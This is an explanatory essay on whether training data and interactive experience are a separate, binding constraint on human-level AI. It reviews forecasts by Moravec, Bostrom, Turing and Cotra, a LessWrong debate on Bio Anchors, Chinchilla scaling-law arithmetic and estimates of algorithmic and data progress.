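# Training data and interactive experience as a separate constraint on human-level AI

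## Hardware, algorithms and experience as inputs to human-level AI

Human-level AI means a computer system that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. Many forecasts of its arrival depend on when computers will match the processing power of a human brain and when researchers will find algorithms that put that power to use. A learning system also needs data or experience to learn from, such as text, recordings, demonstrations or its own attempts at a task. Researchers disagree about whether this third input is scarce enough to slow progress once the hardware and algorithms exist.

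### Two forecasts from the 1990s

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, because robot vision programs could already do a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

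Putting hardware first went against what Moravec had learned as a student. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were good enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program had only about a million instructions a second to work with. After 1990 the figure doubled every year, and machines began to read print and recognise speech.

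The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined hardware and algorithms in one forecast. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his low estimate for hardware. His high estimate of roughly 10¹⁷ came from multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal. If the trend of the time continued, the fastest supercomputers would pass the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high figure between 2015 and 2024. He looked to neuroscience for the algorithms and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years.

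Bostrom wrote in his paper that imitating the brain requires the right learning rules, powerful hardware, an adequate initial architecture and experience, in the form of "a rich flux of sensory input". He thought this input could be "easily provided even with present technology", because cameras, microphones and touch sensors would supply a steady flow, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the system interact with its surroundings. He was more worried about the initial architecture.

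Bostrom considered the third input, experience, and judged it easy to supply. That is fair for raw signal, which a camera can provide. But he did not ask how many years of signal an artificial network would need to learn what a child learns in a few. He did notice a related difficulty: the standard training algorithm requires detailed feedback on every error, and it was unclear where such feedback would come from outside specialised tasks. He treated this as a weakness of the algorithm, which a more brain-like learning rule might avoid.

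In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec had taken his examples from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because computing speed limited them so strongly. Those researchers had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and Hanson questioned why faster chips should help there. Moravec answered that human intuition takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress for the time being, but said bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than had yet been done. He hoped a commercial robot industry would do that work.

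### The brain's processing power and current chips

Most estimates that forecasters use still fall near Bostrom's range. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second plausible (a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Simulating a brain's workings in detail could take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for different levels of detail. For matching what a brain can do, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, which a single current chip exceeds. NVIDIA's Rubin processor, now in full production, is rated at 4 × 10¹⁵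 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on less precise 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, six of them reach 10¹⁷. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million of NVIDIA's older H100s. Each H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so by Carlsmith's figure the stock is enough to match roughly thirty million brains.

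These ratings are theoretical, and a real machine also needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. Even so, a laboratory can now order racks of hardware with brain-scale compute (enough processing power to match a human brain's estimated rate of computation). Carlsmith warned that reaching this level would not by itself produce equally capable AI. Someone still has to create the system, and training it takes far more computing than running it, along with other resources such as data.

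### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) had divided the problem differently half a century earlier. He expected hardware to be the easy part. Machine components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in written conversation would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He thought it would be harder to write the program to fill that storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that sixty programmers could finish in about fifty years if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

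Turing wanted a faster method than programming an adult mind directly, so he considered how an adult mind comes to be the way it is. He named three components: the mind's initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested that one could program something like a child's mind and then teach it, which divided the work into "the child programme and the education process". In present terms, the child programme is the learning algorithm and the education is the training data.

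Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. This holds only if the machine learns as much from each lesson as a child does. If it needs a thousand times as many lessons, education becomes the part of the project that takes the most work.

Turing also argued that the method of teaching matters. Rewards and punishments alone carry very little information, because the amount that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore needs another channel, such as a language, to tell the pupil things directly. Far fewer rewards and punishments would then be needed.

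### How current systems learn

Turing proposed using rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders given in a language. Developers now also combine language with rewards, but they train a model on language first and introduce rewards later. A model is a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, which determine what the model does.

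Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. A language model receives a very large body of text, cut into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each. It predicts each token from those before it, and after each batch of predictions the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next more likely. Nobody has to label the correct answers because the text already contains them, and a page of text yields hundreds of small corrections. Pre-training can therefore use a very large amount of text, but it depends on people having written that text.

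In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The training environment consists of the tasks and the setting in which the model acts, either in software or in the physical world. The grader, which can be a test, a program or a second model, scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, give the example of a software project with a bug. The environment provides the project's files and the tools to edit and run them, the task is to fix the bug, and the grader checks whether a set of tests now passes. Another environment imitates the spreadsheet program Excel. The model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one.

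Turing's complaint that rewards carry little information applies to training models on long tasks. A model may take hundreds of steps to fix a bug and get a single score at the end. If all its attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing under the common training methods, which work by comparing better attempts with worse ones. A task is therefore useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it, so someone has to supply harder tasks as the model improves.

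The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that developers must acquire extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale computing. Earlier gains came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and computing power. Since January 2025, according to the report, gains have come increasingly from later training stages, which include reinforcement learning, and from letting models compute for longer when in use. Forecasts based only on how much text is left therefore omit part of the supply of training data and experience.

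A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. For example, someone who can drive after thirty hours of lessons is more sample-efficient than someone who needs sixty. A better algorithm can raise sample efficiency, so the amount of data a system needs is not fixed.

"More data" can also mean several things. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), separates quantity, quality and coverage:

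| | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data quantity | More of the same kind of material | Further encyclopedia articles like those already in the collection |
| Data quality | The same skills, shown at a higher level | Expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems |
| Data coverage | Skills that the collection does not show at all | How to operate the machines in a factory |

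A developer can have trillions of tokens and still lack coverage of the tasks a model needs to learn. For example, adding more encyclopedia articles will not teach a model to run a lathe if none of them describes the work in enough detail.

### When data is a separate constraint, and when it binds

Data is a separate constraint on human-level AI only if more compute and better algorithms cannot easily replace it. AI's need for data is weak evidence of this, because every learning system uses data.

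Under this test, experience is not a separate constraint in the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Carlsmith mentions, trained on about five million games, all played against itself. A computer can use the rules of Go to work out exactly what follows from each move and who has won at the end, so anyone short of games needs only more compute to generate them.

Speech recognition in the early 1990s needed data that faster hardware could not replace. To build a program called Sphinx II, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. They had to record people speaking because no computer, however fast, could have worked out from first principles how all those people pronounce English.

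The word "cheaply" makes the test hard to apply. A developer can often substitute a simulator or synthetic data (training material that a model or a program produces) for real experience, but whether the substitute is good enough for its price has to be judged case by case.

A separate constraint may still not matter much. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress at a given time, so that adding more of the others helps little. Carnegie Mellon's recordings were a separate input, but they cost only some pizza, so they are unlikely to have held speech recognition back. Moravec made the same point when he conceded to Hanson that if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of computing power, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". Researchers can test whether an input is binding by increasing it while holding the rest fixed and measuring how much performance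 improves. Barber and Denain describe how data could be the binding constraint in reinforcement learning, since a laboratory that adds compute without varied, well-made tasks risks wasting much of it.

Such checks are hard to carry out, partly because compute has a standard unit and data does not. Epoch AI makes this point about units in a guide to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI based on estimates of the brain's computation. The limiting input can also differ between skills and change from year to year. Data might limit progress in robotics while compute limits it in mathematics, and a new algorithm could change the limiting input in either field.

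Three inputs are the main candidates for a constraint that is both separate and binding. The most familiar is text, since pre-training uses it in bulk and people write only a limited amount. The second is experience of physical work and of long tasks, much of which is never written down. A company's files may hold a finished financial model, for instance, but not the steps, false starts and corrections behind it. The third is training environments. Each one needs a realistic setting, tasks of the right difficulty and a grader that the AI model cannot fool, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed found it hard to produce large numbers of them without lowering quality.

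## The argument that brain-based forecasts leave out data

Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and forecast when a developer could afford it. Her Bio Anchors report is about "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was about 2050.

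### How Bio Anchors gets from a brain to a training cost

Cotra's main estimates use one formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it needs to process three or four words, as Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain.

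Larger models need more data. The number of data points needed is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights. Cotra expected P to be about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. In a worked example, she set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many data points.

H, the horizon length, is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word, because each prediction can be checked at once against the actual word. It could be years for running a company. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

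Her example was a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that an hour of play is enough to judge it, and that the model would be somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula then gives about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. But each data point is an hour of play, so the model would have to play for more than seven million years. The games would also have to keep changing, since a model that replays the same few will learn those games but may not learn how to pick up new ones. The $200 million covers the computing but not the cost of making the games.

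Cotra combined several estimates for a transformative model, each with a weight for how likely she thought it was to be right:

| Basis of the estimate | Typical horizon | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | Not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
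| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | Not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

Cotra's middle values for a brain-sized network imply roughly 650 trillion data points. If each takes 32 seconds, training requires about 660 million years of experience. By Cotra's count, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. If each data point instead takes a year, the total is 650 trillion years. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have had about three trillion years of experience between them if they had all reached the age of 32.

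Cotra sketched where so much experience might come from. Many copies of a model could compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The simulations would have to run much faster than real time for training to finish in a reasonable time, so people could take part in only a tiny fraction of it. She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. A model could imitate experts, or people could reward steps that usually turn out well, as parents praise a child for doing homework. These methods save compute by using more informative data from people. Cotra thought a fairly small amount of this data might be enough, because developers could use it to train a small model that then scores the large model's attempts as often as they like.

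She mentioned the risk of a shortage only briefly. She wrote that a more precise forecast would lower its probabilities in case "other key resources such as datasets and environments are not available" when the compute is. In another passage, quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), she expected her model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the very short term, such as by 2025, partly because datasets might not be ready. She did not quantify the adjustment in either passage.

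### The objection that nobody knows which data would be enough

Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, wrote his post in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought the method unsound. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when a computer can draw 20 watts. He argued that engineers use resources too differently from nature for such comparisons to work. Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and there were no better measure, but he thought compute was a better measure.

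In the LessWrong discussion below the post, greghb, a commenter who had worked on tests for language models, thought that training data and environments might be a much bigger bottleneck than compute. He argued that developers had been lucky with GPT-3 because the text it needed already existed, which gave them an obvious way to use more compute. If text turned out not to contain enough of what a model needs, developers would be stuck, and forecasters would have to estimate which other data would be enough. He doubted that anyone knew. The only upper bound he could offer on the data needed was the complete history of the Earth since life began.

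He gave physics as an example. Some textbooks print the answers to their exercises at the back, so a model that had learned to do the exercises would predict those pages better. But it was unclear whether the available text contained enough information to teach a model to do this, or whether researchers could tell if it had learned. He doubted that GPT-3 had. Current models solve much harder physics problems, but their developers also used reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that text alone was enough.

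Another commenter, Parrot, thought the question of which data are needed might be easier than it looked. A person has a finite number of skills and experiences, so researchers could list the skills and use developmental psychology to find the least experience each one requires. This would at least give them a way to study the question, but the results would describe what a child needs, and a network might need different experience or far more of the same kind.

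### Whether money can buy the data

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with greghb on nearly every point. He argued that developers can usually get more data by paying for it. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 trained professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to build environments and collect data. In his view, this only had to work for one task that would be transformative or dangerous.

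The budget's arithmetic is correct, but the money buys less experience than it may seem to. Two thousand people working for five years put in about 20 million hours. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate implies several quadrillion hours of experience, roughly 300 million times as much, which recordings of experts at work could not supply. Kokotajlo's plan therefore needs either environments that a model can keep learning from through repeated use, or a model that learns from far less experience than Cotra's formula assumes.

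In greghb's view, Kokotajlo was generalising from a biased sample. Companies had paid for translated texts and labelled videos, but those datasets existed because they were easy to make. Data that contains the skills needed for a transformative task is harder to produce, and nobody had shown that money would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that such data had only proved too hard to produce with the effort made so far, which might have been small. Both points are fair, because past purchases are weak evidence of how hard it would be to get data that nobody has yet tried to buy.

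They also disagreed about whether one task would be enough. According to greghb, tasks that look separate may depend on the same general ability. A system that can answer any question can also translate, for instance, because someone can ask it how to say a passage in French. If most transformative tasks are like this, developers can't just choose the one with the best data. He admitted that this was speculative. Karnofsky doubted Kokotajlo for a different reason. If there were five or more independent tasks whose automation would transform the world, it would be odd that such transformations have been so rare in history. Their rarity is some evidence that they are hard to bring about, though past inventors may have lacked many things besides data.

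### Whether compute was the real bottleneck

Kokotajlo's second argument was that most of the people he trusted on the subject considered compute the main bottleneck. He also cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more compute tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. According to greghb, the view in language research was quite different. Many of his colleagues thought their tests had little to do with real tasks and that the field did not know what to aim for. Both were reporting the opinions of people they knew, and neither had a measurement.

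The record of Bio Anchors so far is a partial test of this argument. If a lack of data had held AI back more than Cotra allowed for, her forecast should have been too early, but it looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that she was close on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Compute and efficiency together improved 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold her forecast implied. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

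This counts against the idea that a lack of data would soon hold developers back. It is weaker evidence that data hardly mattered, because better data can also help a model learn more from the same compute, and researchers may credit that gain to better algorithms.

### Whether people show that little data is needed

Kokotajlo also pointed out that people become generally intelligent on very little data, all of it from ordinary life, books and conversation. An AI might do the same. greghb replied that a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long evolution. Bio Anchors is about transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and a transformer that starts from random weights cannot learn nearly as much from a lifetime's experience as an infant can.

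Cotra had similarly assumed that researchers were unlikely to design by hand a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, so they would have to train a model until it learned efficiently by itself. Her main reason for taking long horizons seriously is that evolution selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. On this view, it takes an enormous amount of training to produce a model that needs little data, and people's ability to learn from little data is not evidence that developers can skip that training.

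Kokotajlo suggested that researchers could study the brain and copy what evolution had found, or discover that much of the brain's complexity is unnecessary. The result would be a new algorithm, and greghb accepted that a system which could "start with" an infant brain might not need such a large training phase. He objected only that such an algorithm had nothing to do with a forecast based on scaling up transformers. In the extreme case, researchers would copy an adult's brain in full detail, including whatever the adult had learned. Training data would then be no constraint, and the difficulty would lie in scanning and simulating the brain.

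### What each side conceded

Kokotajlo agreed that data deserved some weight but thought Cotra had already given it some. She had put 10% on the possibility that no amount of compute in her range would be enough, and he attributed about half of that to a severe shortage of data or environments. Anyone who disagreed could raise the figure in her spreadsheet. But Cotra defined that 10% as the chance that every estimate fails "even given access to the requisite data and environments". By her definition, a shortage of data is a further risk that should lower the probabilities for all the other estimates too.

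The weakest part of greghb's case was its lack of a forecast. Kokotajlo asked whether ten years with little progress on data meant that greghb expected little in the next ten, and perhaps a 50-year wait for advanced AI. In reply, greghb said he had not worked out how to include data in a timeline, and asked, "How do you forecast when a line of zero slope eventually turns up?"

Karnofsky sided with greghb on most of the specific disagreements. He called the objection one of the most compelling to Bio Anchors, stronger than the Yudkowsky points he had discussed, and said the report would be a lot better if it covered data in more depth. He still kept its overall dates. He thought compute remained an important bottleneck, and that if data became the main one, companies would turn their money and effort to it and have several decades to work on it. The internet would keep growing, and companies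 could record their researchers and contractors at work and design products that collect data. He thought science and engineering were especially suitable for this kind of data collection because so much of the work is already done on computers.

These are reasons to expect a large effort, but they don't establish how long it would take. The timing matters because Karnofsky used Bio Anchors as a "soft upper bound", meaning that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. This bound depends on the assumption that suitable training material will exist by then. Karnofsky included this condition when he combined the compute with "decades more time to produce new innovations and environments".

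### The cost of simulating a world

If nobody has the right data, a developer can try to generate it in a simulation, which replaces the data shortage with a need for more compute. Cotra expected this extra compute to be small, and her formula has no term for it. Text needs almost none, since the computer only has to read the next words from storage. For video games, she understood that running the game took about as much compute as running the model that plays it.

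The forecaster Nuño Sempere questioned whether Cotra's evolution estimate can ignore the compute needed to simulate an environment. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. This total covers only nervous systems, but animals evolved in a world with weather, food and predators, which anyone re-running evolution would also have to simulate. Sempere asked how coarse that simulation could be and still produce intelligent life, and how much compute it would take.

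One commenter replied that simulating the world might take less computation than simulating the brains. If a developer used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second for the world, the total would rise by 40%, which hardly matters in a forecast that spans many powers of ten. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. A square ten metres on each side would get almost 10¹², which the commenter compared to a high-end graphics card of the time and thought was probably enough for detailed physics. A smaller planet would allow more computation per square metre, and using less on empty areas would leave more for the rest.

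Whether the computing budget is enough depends on which creatures need detailed surroundings. Shared among ten billion creatures of human size, it gives each about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. Shared among 10²¹ worms, it gives each only about 4,000 FLOP a second, which is almost nothing. Providing every worm with 10¹¹ FLOP a second would take about 10³² FLOP a second and raise the total from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁸. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the worms' surroundings matter enough to require this.

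Sempere also pointed out that the squares can't run independently, because things move from one to the next, and that skipping empty areas makes it hard to keep the world consistent. Another commenter noted that the compute needed for simulations may not fall as fast as the compute needed for learning algorithms, and Cotra had based her rate of improvement on the algorithms. However, a model might learn enough from fairly simple games played for an extremely long time, in which case simulating the world would take little compute.

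The dispute barely changes Cotra's median date, because she gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%. It matters more to people who use that estimate as an upper limit and argue that AI will arrive this century because developers could by then afford the computation needed to repeat evolution. Developers could not afford it if simulating the world takes millions of times as much computation as simulating the brains.

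### Three ways around a shortage

Since the exchange, developers have tried buying data on a large scale. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue credits much of a year's visible progress to focused collection of high-quality text, tasks and environments, and thinks it explains why OpenAI pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity. If so, Kokotajlo was right that money can buy useful data, and greghb was right that a forecast needs to account for data. A program can check many of the answers in mathematics and computer security, so these fields are a favourable test of whether useful data can be bought.

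**Compute can replace data.** AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself instead of studying human games, and Forethought argues that reinforcement learning can already produce higher-quality data than people do. Letting a model think for longer could further improve its attempts.

**Better algorithms can do without the data.** This seems possible because people learn from far less data than current models do. To show that it is happening, researchers would have to train models on a fixed amount of data and find that those trained with newer methods learn much more from it.

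## Can data be separated from computing power and algorithms?

A developer short of text can also build a larger model, because larger models learn more from each token. To estimate how much text this saves, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data.

### The Chinchilla law

Most later work builds on the law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). At DeepMind they trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

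L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. D is the number of tokens the model is trained on, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from the training runs. The higher an exponent, the faster its term shrinks as N or D grows.

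Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can make the model larger only by training it on less text. At the best split, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss as much as giving it 1% more text, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore use about ten times the text.

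DeepMind checked this against Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, which it had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### How far a larger model can replace text

Suppose a developer starts at the best split and wants to reach the same loss with less text. At that split the size term equals β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the model grows without limit, the size term falls to zero and the data term can take up the whole amount. With D′ for the smaller quantity of text:

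B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With DeepMind's published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the result is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need about 12% of the text.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents too much. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the limit to 7.1. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted the law to a different text collection, with both exponents set equal, and got 0.353, which also gives a limit of 7.1.

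With equal exponents it is easy to work out what a smaller saving costs:

| Text, as a share of the best split | Model size needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 1/4 | 17 times | 4.2 times |
| 1/6 | 420 times | 70 times |
| 1/7 | 190,000 times | 27,000 times |
| Less than 1/7.1 | No size is enough | – |

Extra compute can make up for a mild shortage of text, since training with half the text takes only a quarter more compute, but no amount of compute can make up for a severe shortage.

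An infinitely large model is far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they reach beyond the fitted runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found the largest errors where model size and the amount of text are most out of proportion, as they are for an infinitely large model. The Chinchilla law adds the two terms separately, so the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much text it is trained on. *Skaling* raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which lets them interact. The derivation above still works, because the power applies to the whole sum. The *Skaling* fits to two sets of training runs put the limit between about 2.6 and 8.6, and the ordinary Chinchilla form gives 4.3 to 14 on the same runs. The exact number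 is uncertain, but all of these fits imply that size can replace only a modest multiple of the text.

The limit applies only to transformers that read each text at most once. It doesn't account for what a model gains from repeated or synthetic text, and a new learning algorithm could follow a different curve, as human learning may. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than current models, a gap far too large for the brain's size to explain under this law. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so the law can't be used to identify which skills a model won't learn from a given dataset.

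### Data as the limit in 2022

In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist concluded from DeepMind's formula that data had become the "currently active constraint" on language models. Nostalgebraist argued that more data would help enormously, that making models larger would hardly help, and that most of the recent landmark models were wastefully big.

Under the formula with its published values, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited text added about 0.25. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* pointed out that nostalgebraist had relied on these values, which were badly fitted. The corrected values reduce the data term to about 0.13, which is still more than twice the size term, so the conclusion that Gopher was limited more by data than by size still holds. For Chinchilla, the corrected terms are about 0.08 each.

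Data was the binding constraint for Gopher, even though DeepMind's collection held more tokens than any of its models had been trained on. Developers had spent their compute on model size because an earlier scaling law recommended it. DeepMind removed the constraint without collecting more text, by dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and training data. Nostalgebraist's post matters for what happens after that correction. Once developers train at the best split, they need more text with every increase in compute, and they can't remove the constraint by rebalancing again.

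### Eighteen years for algorithms, three for datasets

The Chinchilla law covers only systems that developers already know how to train. To see what had held back entire fields, Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016) compared six famous results in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* and counted how long each had come after its main algorithm and its main dataset:

| Result | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
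|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross compared the dates of major AI breakthroughs with the dates when the algorithms and datasets they used first appeared. On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithms and under 3 years after the datasets. He suggested that the algorithms needed for a breakthrough have often already been published but good data for them is missing, and that the field might advance ten times faster if it put datasets first.

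The dates are inconsistent, though. He dated each algorithm from its first proposal, even though the winning systems used later variants. Watson's documents came from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and other sources, and he dated them from an update a year before the match. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as its result. When a team collects data for a project, the data will always be new, even if something else had been holding the project back.

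The comparison leaves out hardware. Subtracting the lags shows that all six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992, so slow computers could explain the delays equally well, as Moravec argued for the same period. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess, so a column for hardware would also have shown a short lag there. The Atari "dataset" is a program for playing old video games, in which a model uses compute to generate its own experience.

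Wissner-Gross also chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. A fair test would include good datasets that led to nothing for twenty years, and algorithms that worked immediately on data that had long been available. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* measures progress in image recognition more broadly, and attributes about 45% of it to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. This counts against a general rule that data comes first, although it can't show how much later the progress would have come without ImageNet, the field's standard dataset.

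He thought that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works. Machines now pass the exams, but their developers also used far more computing power and the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

### Better data inside "algorithmic progress"

Many forecasts now include a rate of software progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this rate from 231 results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. It extended the Chinchilla law so that each parameter and each token counts for more each year, and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. That is close to the threefold yearly gain that Cotra's forecast missed. The published version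 gives a wide 90% interval for the halving time, from 2 to 22 months.

This method accounts for how many tokens a model was trained on but not for their quality, so it counts any gain from better text as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that most of the recent gain comes from better text. His best example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributed to a larger training set that is much closer to the skills people test. Millidge based his argument on experience in the field and said that he had no detailed evidence.

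Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, has moved much of the way towards this view. Writing for Epoch AI, he guesses that software progress is now about tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that gain. He thinks much of it came from better data, especially text written by a stronger model to train a weaker one. He doubts that this is the full explanation, because some studies that exclude models trained on such text still find very fast progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page now counts data quality as part of the total.

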